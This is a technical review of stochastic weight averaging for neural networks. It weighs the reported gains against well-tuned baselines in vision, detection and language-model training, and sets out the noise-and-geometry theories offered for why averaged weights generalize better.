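With the same amount of training, SWA improved accuracy by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and by about 0.3 on CIFAR-10. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, this meant classifying 64 more of the 10,000 test images correctly. Accuracy across conventional runs had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.36 points, so the CIFAR-100 gains are unlikely to be due to chance, and the CIFAR-10 gains are probably real but small.

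The paper's introduction reports larger gains for these three architectures, over 1.3 points on CIFAR-100 and over 0.4 on CIFAR-10. Only the longer runs support those figures, and in them SWA had up to 50% more training than its baseline. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, 0.69 of the 1.33 points came after the first budget ran out. Izmailov and colleagues could defend the comparison because conventional training is supposed to stop improving after one budget. But they took the budgets from earlier papers, and they list no conventional run of 1.5 budgets to confirm this.

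On ImageNet, ten epochs of SWA after conventional training raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.15% to 76.97%, ResNet-152 from 78.31% to 78.94%, and DenseNet-161 from 77.65% to 78.44%. Most of the improvement came in the first five epochs. Here too, there was no control run in which the same networks trained for ten more epochs without averaging, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from averaging and how much from the extra training.

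The paper's most striking result came from a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 from random weights for 300 epochs at a fixed learning rate of 0.05. The team averaged the weights from the end of each epoch, starting at epoch 140. The individual checkpoints reached about 65% accuracy, and the averaged weights reached 81.7%.

The gain of almost 17 points is measured against networks that a constant learning rate had kept at low accuracy. Conventional training of the same architecture reached 80.82% in 200 epochs. The averaged network beat that by about 0.9 points, but took 100 more epochs. SWA from a pretrained network did better, reaching 82.15% in the same 300 epochs.

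### Averaging or extra training?

Object detection experiments include the control missing on ImageNet, which is the same extra training without averaging. In *SWA Object Detection*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020) took finished detectors, which draw boxes around objects in photographs, and trained them further with a learning rate that fell from high to low within every epoch. They scored both the checkpoint from the low end of each cycle and the average of those checkpoints' weights. The scores are average precision (AP), out of 100, on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes.

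| Detector | Before extra training | Best single checkpoint in 12 extra epochs | Mean of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 36.5 | 37.2 | 37.8 |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 36.6 | 37.3 | 38.0 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 38.2 | 38.6 | 39.1 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 40.8 | 40.7 | 41.7 |
| VFNetX | 52.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |

The first three detectors had trained for only 12 epochs before the experiment, and extra training alone accounts for about half of their improvement. The last two had trained for longer, and more training did not improve them, but averaging their weights still added about one point. If anything, the comparison understates the effect of averaging, because the baseline is the best of twelve checkpoints, chosen with hindsight.

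Averaging did not work with every learning rate. Zhang and colleagues also trained the larger Mask R-CNN for 24 epochs at a constant rate of 0.02, its original starting rate. Single checkpoints scored between 32.8 and 34.8. Averaging the weights of all 24 gave a model that scored 40.6, about six points above the best of them but slightly below the detector the team had started from. Two lower constant rates did no better than 40.7.

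### Forty-two tasks

The 2018 paper covered one kind of problem, and later papers mostly reported cases where the method worked. In *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022) ran a broader comparison over 42 combinations of model and dataset, nearly always with at least three random seeds. Their version of SWA kept the baseline's learning-rate schedule and averaged its checkpoints once per epoch, starting 50%, 60%, 75% or 90% of the way through training, as chosen on validation data. This differs from the original method, but it makes the comparison clean because both networks come from the same run.

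They also tested sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a rival method. Before each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It measures the slope there, then uses that slope to update the original weights. This steers training towards low-loss weights whose surroundings also have low loss. SAM calculates the slope twice per step instead of once, which roughly doubles the computation compared with ordinary training.

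| Kind of task | Tasks | SWA above baseline | Smallest and largest change from SWA (points) | SWA above SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 8 | 5 | −0.12, +1.88 | 0 |
| Learning from unlabeled images | 12 | 9 | −0.09, +1.04 | 8 |
| Language | 10 | 5 | −0.30, +0.40 | 0 |
| Graphs | 12 | 10 | −0.17, +1.90 | 10 |

SWA raised the score on 29 tasks, lowered it on 12 and left one unchanged. The median change was about 0.1 points, and many changes were smaller than their standard errors. Five gains exceeded one point. The units differ between tasks, so point changes are not directly comparable. On a molecule dataset, a gain of 1.90 points from a score of 25.65 is a relative improvement of about 7%.

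SAM outperformed SWA on 24 of the 42 tasks, including every image-classification and language task, but did worse on most graph tasks. Averaging the checkpoints of a SAM run beat both methods in just under half the cases. SWA's main advantage in this comparison is that it adds almost no computation. Its worst result was a loss of 0.30 points, and it gained more than a point on some tasks.

Kaddour and colleagues concluded that SWA does not work well with transformers, but the vision transformers and language models in their study started from pretrained weights and were fine-tuned fairly briefly. The short fine-tuning, rather than the architecture, could explain the poor results. Later results on transformers trained from scratch are better.

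The Wide ResNet-28-10, the one architecture used in both the 2018 and 2022 experiments, shows how much the baseline matters. On CIFAR-10, the 2022 baseline scored 96.78% without averaging. That is higher than the 96.45% SWA reached in 2018 with equal training, and about the same as SWA with 1.5 budgets. Adding SWA to the better baseline lowered the score by 0.05 points. The newer runs used a smoother decay and stronger data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), which probably explains the difference.

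A good baseline doesn't always reduce the gain from SWA, though. On CIFAR-100 the two conventional scores were nearly the same, 80.82% and 80.93%, but SWA added 1.62 points in 2022, compared with 0.64 in 2018. Perhaps there is more left to gain on CIFAR-100 because it has a tenth as many examples per class as CIFAR-10.

The 2022 team also briefly tried the original recipe, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with a constant learning rate of 0.05 over the last quarter of the run. The resulting average was 0.66 points worse than the average from the ordinary decaying schedule. SWA had gained only 0.13 points on that network with the decaying schedule, so the constant-rate version ended below the baseline. The team tested only one constant rate on one network, and a lower rate might have done better.

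### Unfamiliar data

Averaging seems to help more when the test data differ in kind from the training data. In domain generalization, a classifier might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then be tested on sketches. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) adapts SWA to this problem. It averages the weights after every step instead of every epoch, starting when the validation loss first stops improving and ending when that loss has clearly begun to rise.

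The team's method raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 63.3% to 66.9%, a reported gain of 3.6 points. But the 63.3% baseline comes from earlier published results, and on the largest benchmark the team trained three times as long as the earlier work had. The longer training alone raised the baseline there from 40.9% to 44.0%. When the team reran the baseline on all five benchmarks, it averaged 64.2%, so the fairer figure for the method's gain is 2.7 points. Plain SWA averaged 65.6%, 1.4 points above the rerun baseline, but it was slightly worse than the baseline on one benchmark.

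Cha and colleagues also tested both methods on ImageNet, which allows a direct comparison of familiar and unfamiliar images. On the ordinary test set, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 76.9% with SWA and to 77.0% with their denser average. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same objects, it rose from 36.7% to 37.5% with SWA and to 38.8% with the denser average. Compared with the ordinary test set, the gain on the renditions was twice as large for SWA and about four times as large for the denser average.

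*Parameter Averaging in Link Prediction* (2025) also supports ending the averaging once overfitting begins. It tested averaging on knowledge graphs, where a model predicts missing connections between things, and found that averaging beat conventional training. It also compared plain SWA, which includes every checkpoint it receives, even overfitted ones, with an adaptive variant that updates the average only while validation results improve. On one large graph, plain SWA fitted the training data better, but the adaptive variant was consistently better on new data.

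### Reaching a target sooner

The best evidence on training time comes from the LAWA and EMA tests by Ajroldi and colleagues. They used seven tasks from AlgoPerf, a benchmark for comparing training algorithms. Other researchers had set its demanding target scores by heavily tuning four algorithms. The baseline was NadamW, a widely used relative of SGD, with the settings that had performed best in earlier AlgoPerf work. The team tuned only the averaging.

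With weight averaging, training reached the target in an average of 78% of the steps the baseline needed. Across all tasks, computing time fell from 636 GPU-hours to 548 with LAWA and 540 with EMA, a saving of about 15%. This is smaller than the saving in steps, presumably because the tasks that took the most computing time gained less. Averaging still sped up training when the team changed the peak learning rate. It also did so with Distributed Shampoo, a more elaborate and faster training algorithm, on the one task where they tried it.

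These savings depend on knowing the target in advance and stopping on reaching it. The team also let every run continue to the end, compared the best validation score from each over three seeds, and described the improvement from averaging as "minimal but consistent". For predicting clicks on advertisements, the loss fell from 0.1237 to 0.1235. The clearest gain was in translation, where the model is a large transformer. This is another reason to doubt that transformers themselves are the problem.

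The learning-rate schedule explains why the time saving is so much larger than the final gain. Ajroldi and colleagues found that averaging the weights partway through a long run performs about as well as a separate, shorter run whose learning rate has already decayed. The averaged weights therefore perform well while the ordinary weights are still noisy, but the ordinary weights catch up once their learning rate decays.

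The team tested averaging on a speech-recognition model with three learning-rate schedules. Averaging substantially improved the final result when the rate didn't decay or decayed to only half its peak. When the rate decayed to zero, the averaged and ordinary networks performed almost equally well.

Across the seven tasks, decay and averaging together gave the best results. Averaging without decay was worse than decay alone on every task except medical image reconstruction, where the scores varied too much between runs to tell which was better. On two tasks, averaging without decay reached the target, but later than the other methods.

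### Language models

Language-model developers report some of the largest gains from averaging, usually measured before learning-rate decay. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* reports that averaging constant-rate checkpoints raised ByteDance's scores on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, from 31.1 to 36.6 for a model with 13 billion weights and from 54.3 to 61.6 for one with 100 billion.

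To compare averaging with learning-rate decay, the same team split the smaller model's training into two branches after 1.4 trillion tokens and trained each on another 250 billion. One branch kept its learning rate constant and the other decayed it. The average of the constant-rate checkpoints was well ahead of both branches at first, but level with the decayed branch by the end. Averages from the early part of a decay phase also scored about as well as the fully decayed model, and sometimes better for the larger models. Averaging added little once the learning rate was very low.

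The remaining advantage also faded with further training. Models that continued training from an average had a slightly lower loss at first but ended with the same loss as models that continued from the latest checkpoint. Fine-tuning on example conversations and instructions sometimes gave better results when it started from an average.

The ByteDance team offers a short derivation of why merging helps, and with one more step it also explains these shrinking gains. Treat the loss near a minimum as a bowl with Hessian H, and let δᵢ be the displacement of checkpoint i from the minimum. With k checkpoints, the mean has a lower loss than the checkpoints have on average if

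Σᵢ≠ⱼ δᵢᵀHδⱼ < (k − 1) Σᵢ δᵢᵀHδᵢ

The team reads this as a requirement that is easier to meet when the checkpoints lie on opposite sides of the minimum. In a bowl that curves upward in every direction, though, it holds for any checkpoints that are not all identical. Subtracting the left side from the right and dividing by 2k² gives the size of the gain:

average loss of the checkpoints − loss of the mean = (1 / 2k²) Σᵢ<ⱼ (δᵢ − δⱼ)ᵀH(δᵢ − δⱼ)

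Every term on the right depends on the distance between two checkpoints and on the curvature along the line joining them. With a single weight, a curvature of 1 and two checkpoints a distance of 2 apart, the gain is 0.5. If the checkpoints are only 0.2 apart, it is 0.005. Bringing them ten times closer makes averaging a hundred times less valuable, and bringing checkpoints closer together is exactly what decay does. (The formula compares the mean with its own members. It doesn't say whether the mean beats a network that decay has produced.)

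*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) is about training language models to handle long documents. The mean of the last four checkpoints from training at a constant learning rate beat the latest checkpoint at all eleven training lengths. On average, it lowered LongPPL, a measure of prediction error on long texts, from 2.284 to about 2.20. The spacing of the checkpoints hardly mattered.

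*AMUSE* (2026) found that SWA, LAWA and PMA all substantially improved a model of 124 million weights, again with a constant learning rate, which the researchers had tuned. All three still did worse than the paper's own method, which computes the gradient at a different point. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a released model that is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints, with larger shares for the newer ones, and reports that the average was stronger than any of the six. None of these three results compares averaging with training the same model under a fully decayed learning rate.

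### Against a well-tuned baseline

Developers who did compare averages with decayed language models found much smaller gains. The report on NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) covers a run of 25 trillion tokens. While the learning rate was constant, averaging improved benchmark results by 2 to 4 points. This slightly overstates the gain, because the team tried three window lengths at each checkpoint and kept the best. The learning rate then decayed over 5 trillion tokens, and averages over 1 and 1.5 trillion tokens were no better than checkpoints from that phase. The team suggests that other developers saw a benefit because their decay phases were shorter. It still chose an average over 500 billion tokens as its final model, so averaging evidently did no harm.

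*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) similarly reports that no checkpoint average was better on all four groups of tests than the single checkpoint the model's developers had already selected. They tried averages over checkpoints from the decay phase, with different windows and shares, and ranked them on each group.

*Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports small differences in how many bits a small language model needs to encode each byte of text, where fewer is better. An exponential average of 16 checkpoints needed 0.0011 ± 0.0003 fewer bits per byte than the final weights. An equal-weight average of 32 checkpoints, which reached twice as far back and most resembled SWA, needed 0.0008 ± 0.0004 more. Including older checkpoints can evidently hurt results more than the reduction in noise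 helps.

Compared with a well-tuned baseline that has full learning-rate decay and the same amount of training, averaging can reasonably be expected to improve results by a few tenths of a percentage point or not at all. Gains of one to two points occur mainly on CIFAR-100 and some graph tasks, and averaging seems to help more on unfamiliar data. For large language models with a long decay phase, the expected gain is close to zero. There is better evidence that averaging saves time, roughly a fifth of the steps on AlgoPerf, but only for users who can stop early.

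## Why does training at a constant learning rate circle the centre without reaching it?

At a constant learning rate, batch noise eventually pushes the weights away from the minimum as fast as the slope pulls them back. In a network with many weights, their distance from the minimum then stays roughly constant, so training almost never comes near the minimum, even though no barrier stops it. An average of the weights over many steps gets much closer, because iterates far apart in training carry mostly unrelated noise, which largely cancels.

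Izmailov and colleagues took this explanation of SWA from *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017). Mandt, Hoffman and Blei wanted to use the scatter of SGD to estimate how uncertain a model's parameters are. This explanation is the best understood of the reasons why an average might lie where training does not go.

### A bowl with noise

Mandt and colleagues assume that the steps are small and that the loss near the minimum is a bowl that curves upward in every direction. They also assume that the error in each batch's slope follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread throughout the region.

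It is easiest to start with one direction. Let w be the displacement from the minimum, h the curvature, c the variance of the slope from one training example to the next, and B the batch size. The slope on a batch is then hw plus an error ξ with variance c/B, and a step with learning rate α is

w ← (1 − αh)w − αξ

The first term shrinks the displacement and the second adds fresh noise. The variance s² of the displacement stops changing when the two effects balance:

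s² = (1 − αh)²s² + α²c/B

Solving for s² gives

s² = αc / (Bh(2 − αh)) ≈ αc / (2Bh)

The typical distance s therefore grows with the square root of the learning rate. For the one-weight network with losses (w − 1)² and (w − 3)², the curvature is 2, the variance c is 4 and the batch size is 1. The weight ends up scattered around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.33 at a learning rate of 0.1, and 0.10 at a learning rate of 0.01.

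With many weights, the iterates form a Gaussian cloud centred on the minimum. A covariance matrix Σ describes its size and shape. If C is the covariance of the slopes of single examples, Σ satisfies

HΣ + ΣH = (α/B)C

The loss at displacement w exceeds the minimum by ½wᵀHw. Averaged over the cloud, the excess is

½ tr(HΣ) = (α/4B) tr(C)

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The curvature has dropped out of the right-hand side. A steeper direction holds the weights more tightly, but each unit of distance costs more there, and the two effects cancel.

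Most image classifiers train with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. Mandt and colleagues show that this changes the size of the cloud but not its shape. With the common fraction of 0.9, the cloud is the same as that of plain SGD at ten times the learning rate.

Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues (2023), in *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate*, derived the same square-root law without adding noise by hand. They gave each training example its own bowl-shaped loss, with its own lowest point. An experiment with a ResNet-34 on ImageNet had suggested this model. Three quarters of the way through training, one large step down the slope of the loss on a batch of 512 images cut that loss from 1.8 to 0.5, well below the average of about 1 for a fully trained network. Only much smaller steps reduced the loss on other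 images. Each batch evidently pulls the weights towards a point where its own loss is low.

In this picture, each step has a part that points towards the common minimum and a part that points sideways. In a space with many dimensions, a random push is nearly always almost perpendicular to the direction of the minimum. By Pythagoras' theorem, a sideways push of length α‖ξ‖ adds α²‖ξ‖² to r², the squared distance from the minimum. If the curvature is h in every direction, the inward part of the step removes about 2αhr². The two are equal when r² = α‖ξ‖²/(2h), and the weights then circle at that distance.

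### What averaging does to the noise

Suppose K iterates are drawn independently from the same cloud. Their mean is also centred on the minimum, but its covariance is Σ/K. Averaging therefore reduces the expected excess loss from ½ tr(HΣ) to ½ tr(HΣ)/K, and the typical distance from the minimum by a factor of √K. With 20 checkpoints, the mean has a twentieth of the expected excess loss of a single checkpoint and is typically about 4.5 times closer to the minimum.

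Checkpoints from one run are not fully independent, since each starts from where the last one left off. If neighboring checkpoints are Δ steps apart, their correlation in a direction of curvature h is ρ = (1 − αh)^Δ. From a formula that Sandler and colleagues derive, the variance of the mean is

(s²/K) · [1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/K)ρᵏ], with k running from 1 to K − 1

The bracket is 1 for independent checkpoints and grows with ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty checkpoints reduce the variance only as much as seven independent ones would. With a correlation of 0.9, they reduce it less than two independent ones would.

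The correlation depends strongly on the curvature. Consider plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 and one checkpoint every 400 steps. In a direction of curvature 1, neighboring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.02, so twenty of them count for about nineteen. In a direction of curvature 0.01 the correlation is 0.96, and the same twenty count for 1.3. Averaging therefore removes the noise from sharp directions and leaves flat ones almost as they were. (The weights also take about 10,000 steps to settle in such a flat direction, so a short run may not have formed its full cloud there.)

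Saving checkpoints more often doesn't solve this. Mandt and colleagues show that averaging every iterate over a long window of T steps leaves a variance of about c/(TBh²) in each direction, which doesn't depend on the learning rate. Larger steps spread the iterates more widely but also make the correlation between them fade sooner, and the two effects cancel. Only a longer window or a larger batch makes the mean more accurate.

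### A million dimensions

So far, the model implies that iterates are noisier than their mean, but it doesn't explain why training never passes near the centre. In one dimension it would do so all the time, because the weight keeps crossing from one side to the other, so the explanation depends on the number of dimensions.

If the iterates form a cloud with a variance of 1 in each of a million independent directions, an iterate's squared distance from the centre is the sum of a million squared displacements that each average 1. This sum is about 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of only about 1,400. The distance itself is therefore 1,000, give or take 0.7, so nearly all iterates lie in a thin shell around the centre.

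The mean of 20 independent iterates has a variance of 1/20 in each direction. Its squared distance from the centre is about 50,000, so its distance is about 224.

How likely is a single iterate to lie within 224 of the centre? The squared distance X follows a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. With D dimensions, a standard bound holds for any positive number t:

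P(X ≤ q) ≤ e^(tq) · (1 + 2t)^(−D/2)

With D = 1,000,000 and q = 50,000, the bound is tightest at t = 9.5, where it equals

e^475,000 · 20^(−500,000) ≈ e^(−1,022,866)

The two factors compare density and volume. The cloud is e^475,000 times denser at a distance of 224 from the centre than at 1,000, so an iterate is more likely to land near any given point close to the centre than near any given point on the shell. But the ball of radius 224 has only 20^(−500,000) times the volume of the ball of radius 1,000, which far outweighs the difference in density. A longer run does not help, because even a billion billion iterates would raise the bound by a factor of only about e^41.

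| Directions | Typical distance of one iterate | Typical distance of the mean of 20 | Chance that one iterate lies that close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.71 | about 7 in a million |
| 100 | 10 | 2.2 | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 224 | below e^(−1,000,000) |

SGD at a constant learning rate is very unlikely to reach the centre, because the centre occupies a vanishing share of the volume that the noise explores. No barrier surrounds the centre; the loss falls all the way in, and gradient descent without noise would reach the minimum. A lower learning rate would shrink the whole shell on which the iterates lie towards the centre.

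Training also couldn't stay at the centre if it started there. Suppose that αh is 0.01 in every direction and that a run starts exactly at the minimum. Batch noise alone would move the weights about 141 away in one step. After three steps they would be about 242 away, which is farther than the mean of 20 iterates.

The shell also explains a picture in the original SWA paper. Izmailov and colleagues mapped the loss of a ResNet-164 on the plane through the first, middle and last points of a training run, and saw training move around the edge of the low-loss region. In the million-dimensional example, three independent iterates form a triangle with sides of about 1,414. The lowest point on its plane is the middle of the triangle, 577 from the minimum. A map of that plane would show three equally high points around a hollow, with their mean at the bottom. But the map would be misleading about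 the rest of the run, because a fourth independent iterate, just as far from the minimum as the other three, would project onto almost exactly the middle of the triangle. Izmailov and colleagues warn that their maps don't show the loss of the other iterates.

### Does a real network behave like this?

Mandt and colleagues tested the predicted covariance on linear and logistic regressions with 3 to 11 input features and found very good agreement. This supports their treatment of the noise, but it is weak evidence about neural networks, because the loss of a regression is already bowl-shaped and, with at most 11 dimensions, the weights concentrate only weakly in a shell around the centre.

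In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested how well a quadratic bowl describes the loss. They trained a language model with 150 million weights on 3 billion tokens. At every tenth of the run, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation around the current weights, trained on the approximation for another tenth, and compared the result with the real run. With a batch size of 64, an approximation made in the first 60% of training predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for at most 0.3% of the run. An approximation made at the 80% mark stayed that accurate for 5.2% of the run, and one made at the 90% mark for 8.4%.

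That is encouraging for SWA, but SWA averages over the whole last quarter of a run. The learning rate in these runs was also falling, which keeps the weights closer to the point where the approximation is made than a constant rate would. The approximation also leaves out any directions in which the loss curves downward. A bowl is probably a fair local description late in training, but not an accurate one over the full stretch that SWA covers.

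The noise is less uniform than in the million-dimensional example. By the formula s² ≈ αc/2Bh, equal noise in every direction would give a cloud that is longest in the flat directions, while noise proportional to the curvature would give a round one. In *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) found that the noise variance in single fully connected layers grew as a power of the curvature. The exponent was close to 1 for networks trained on squared error and up to about 1.4 for networks trained on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. With an exponent of 1.4, the variance of the cloud grows as h^0.4, so the cloud is longer in the sharp directions. A direction a hundred times sharper than another has 2.5 times the spread.

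Noise that differs between directions makes the shell an ellipsoid but doesn't remove it. Even if only 1,000 directions shared most of the noise equally, the chance of an iterate lying as close to the centre as the mean of 20 iterates would still be below e^(−1,000). The argument would fail only if a handful of directions carried nearly all the noise.

A more serious objection is that the noise might weaken as SGD nears the centre. If one set of weights fit every training example perfectly, every batch would have a slope of zero there, and SGD could settle at the minimum without lowering its learning rate. Zhang and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on cross-entropy with fixed labels reaches this state only as its weights grow without limit. At any finite weights, some noise remains. It could still be much weaker near the centre than on the shell, in which case it keeps training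 away from the centre less strongly than the model predicts.

Sandler and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 image classifier on ImageNet in two runs that shared a start and then used different batches. The distance from the moving weights of one run to the final weights of the other fell steadily and then levelled off. The model predicts this plateau, because two independent points on one shell lie about √2 times its radius apart. The distance would have kept falling towards zero if both runs had been closing in on one minimum, and it would have grown if they had been wandering freely.

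The result is consistent with a shell but doesn't prove there is one. It comes from one pair of runs and gives the distance between two solutions, not the distance from either to the minimum, whose position is unknown. Two runs that had settled at different points on a flat valley floor would also stay a constant distance apart. The same study supported the model's prediction about averaging. The mean of two ImageNet checkpoints, taken many steps apart, was significantly more accurate than the network from the unaveraged run.

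### Symmetric networks as a visible centre

*Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (Huang, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) offers a way around not knowing where the minimum is. It concerns tasks with a symmetry, such as recognizing objects in photographs that may be turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Networks for these tasks are usually trained on rotated copies of the images, which teaches them to give approximately, but not exactly, the same answer for every rotation.

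For some settings of the weights, every layer respects the symmetry, so the answer is exactly the same for every rotation. These settings form a flat subspace of weight space. Huang and colleagues assume that training ends near a minimum inside this subspace. Since the training data contain every rotation equally often, the Hessian and the noise covariance each split into a part within the subspace and a part at right angles to it, with no cross terms. The displacement at right angles therefore behaves as if it had its own noise source and its own bowl, centred on the subspace.

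Without noise, a run that started in the subspace would stay there, because the slope on the full data has no component leading out of it. A single batch pushes the weights out because it does not contain all the rotations in equal numbers. If symmetric networks take up a quarter of the million dimensions in the earlier example, noise in the other 750,000 keeps an iterate about 866 from the subspace, while the mean of 20 independent iterates lies about 194 away. The loss due to asymmetry should be inversely proportional to the number of well-separated checkpoints averaged. The researchers show that when the average includes closely spaced, correlated iterates, the benefit also keeps growing as the window gets longer.

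This is useful because anyone can measure how symmetric a network is. Huang and colleagues classified all four rotations of each test image and recorded the share that received the most common answer.

| Network and data | Accuracy before and after SWA (%) | Agreement across rotations before and after SWA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 87.8, 89.8 | 93.0, 95.6 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 58.5, 67.4 | 86.9, 93.6 |
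| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 65.9, 74.9 | 87.9, 96.1 |
| ViT-S, ImageNet-100 | 61.6, 76.3 | 88.7, 96.0 |
| ViG-Tiny, ImageNet-100 | 72.4, 72.2 | 91.1, 93.0 |

Agreement rose in all twelve combinations of network and image dataset. Some of this increase is automatic, since the predictions of a network that classifies more images correctly will also agree more often. The last row of the table is stronger evidence because agreement improved there without any gain in accuracy. The same happened with molecules, which a network should classify identically in any orientation. Agreement rose in all nine combinations of dataset and rotation group, while accuracy rose in four and fell in five.

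The team also measured asymmetry loss, which is how far the predicted probabilities for an image differ from their average over its rotations. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, SWA reduced this loss about sixfold, from 0.161 to 0.026, while the overall loss fell only from 1.652 to 1.359. The asymmetry loss shrank by a larger factor than the overall loss in all twelve cases. For four rotations, the theory gives a lower limit of at most 4/3 for the ratio between the two factors. Simple fully connected networks had ratios close to this, at 1.14 and 1.44, but the deep convolutional networks had ratios between 2.2 and 5.1. These larger ratios are consistent with a lower limit, but the theory does not explain them. It assumes extremely wide networks that already fit their data almost perfectly.

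The size of the gains also calls for caution, because SWA involved extra epochs of training, which may account for part of the improvement. An accuracy of 65.9% is also low for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, even allowing for the harder task of recognizing rotated images.

The cleanest test used a small artificial problem. Huang and colleagues built an exactly symmetric network and trained an ordinary network of the same size to match its outputs, so they knew one perfect, symmetric solution in advance. They started training from randomly disturbed copies of that solution. The true loss stayed close to its quadratic approximation as the weights moved back towards the solution. With a long enough averaging window, the ratio settled above the predicted lower limit of about 1.31. The run stayed around the known minimum, but the researchers note that a real run may move from one basin to another,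 which a single-basin model cannot represent.

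## Are averaged solutions flatter, and does that explain the gains?

Averaged networks often lie in flatter parts of the loss than conventionally trained ones, but not on every task. Whether flatness explains why they do better on new data is much less certain. On one task, averaging raised the score without changing the largest curvature. A rival explanation, which doesn't depend on flatness, is that a network with averaged weights behaves like an ensemble.

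### A test loss slightly out of place

Izmailov and colleagues started from the observation that the training and test loss surfaces have similar shapes but are slightly shifted relative to each other, so their lowest points don't quite coincide. This shift hardly affects the test loss at a flat minimum, but can raise it substantially at a sharp one. On this view, SWA does well because it lands in the middle of a wide region of low loss, where a small shift in any direction is harmless. Conventional training stops near the edge of that region, where a shift in the wrong direction raises the loss steeply.

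To compare widths, the team moved the weights of a ResNet-164 trained on CIFAR-100 away from the SWA point in ten random directions and measured training loss and test error. They did the same from the end point of conventional training (the SGD point). Both curves were considerably wider around the SWA point. Width in random directions roughly measures average curvature. At a small distance t from a minimum, the loss in a random direction rises on average by ½t² tr(H)/D, where H is the Hessian of the loss and D is the number of weights, so a handful of steep directions among millions could go unnoticed.

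Every random step away from the SGD point raised the test error, but moving to the SWA point lowered it by about 1.5 points, so the direction between them is clearly not typical. The team therefore plotted training and test curves along the line through both points, for the ResNet-164 and for a VGG-16, and found no barrier. The SGD point lay near the edge of a wide, flat stretch of training loss, close to a steep rise, and the SWA point lay well inside. The training and test curves were visibly misaligned, and the point with the lowest training loss was far from the best on test data.

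The training loss at the SWA point was often slightly higher than at the SGD point. A symmetric, bowl-shaped loss can explain this, because the mean of a few dozen noisy checkpoints still contains some noise. But it doesn't explain SWA's lower test error, since a run with a decaying learning rate would end near the same minimum.

### Valleys with one steep side

He, Huang and Yuan (2019), in *Asymmetric Valleys*, suggested that the low regions of real networks are lopsided. They call a direction asymmetric if, over some range of distances from the solution, the slope of the loss is below p on one side and above c·p on the other, with c greater than 1. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, they found a direction in which the slope between 0.6 and 2 units out was below 0.03 on one side and above 0.45 on the other. They trained five architectures on four image datasets, five times each, and always found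 directions with c above 2. (They drew directions whose entries lie between 0 and 1. If the draws were uniform, any two directions had a cosine of about 0.75, so the search covered a narrow cone of weight space. It shows that lopsided directions exist, but not how common they are.)

An example with a single weight w shows what averaging does in such a valley. The training loss is −10w to the left of zero and w to the right, so the left side is ten times steeper. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no noise, a step from the left side moves the weight 1 to the right, and a step from the right side moves it 0.1 to the left. A run that starts at −0.05 jumps to 0.95, then moves down in steps of 0.1 to 0.05 and back to −0.05. Ten of the eleven points in this cycle are on the right side, where the slope is gentler, and the mean of all eleven is 0.45.

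Now let the test loss have the same shape but lie 0.4 to the left or to the right, with equal probability.

| Weight | Training loss | Test loss, shifted left | Test loss, shifted right | Average test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (training minimum) | 0 | 0.4 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 0.45 (mean of the cycle) | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The mean has a higher training loss than the minimum but a much lower expected test loss, the same pattern Izmailov and colleagues had seen. The minimum has a higher expected test loss because it is right next to the wall.

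He and colleagues proved general versions of both steps. If the shift is equally likely to go either way in each asymmetric direction, a point moved a moderate distance towards the gentle sides has a lower expected test loss than the training minimum. And in one dimension, the mean of the SGD iterates lies on the gentle side. Their proof of the second result assumes the noise is no larger than the slope on the gentle side, but near a minimum the noise is usually larger. The mean still lies on the gentle side in that case. The weight then spends time at each point roughly in proportion to e^(−L(w)/T), where L is the loss and T is the effective temperature, which rises with the learning rate and the noise. With slopes of 10 and 1, the mean is T(1/1 − 1/10) = 0.9T from the minimum.

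They also checked the assumption that the test curve is shifted relative to the training curve. Along one asymmetric direction of a ResNet-110, moving the test curve sideways by 0.4 reduced the largest gap between the two curves from 0.22 to 0.03.

In their main experiment, they ran SWA on CIFAR-100 and then continued from the averaged point with SGD at a small learning rate. For a ResNet-110, training accuracy rose from 94.98% to 97.52% while test accuracy fell from 78.94% to 78.29%. For a ResNet-164, training accuracy rose from 97.48% to 99.12% while test accuracy fell from 80.69% to 76.56%. The drop for the ResNet-164 is probably exaggerated, since conventional training of the same architecture had reached 78.49% in 2018. But in both cases SGD moved away from the averaged point to weights with lower training loss and worse test accuracy.

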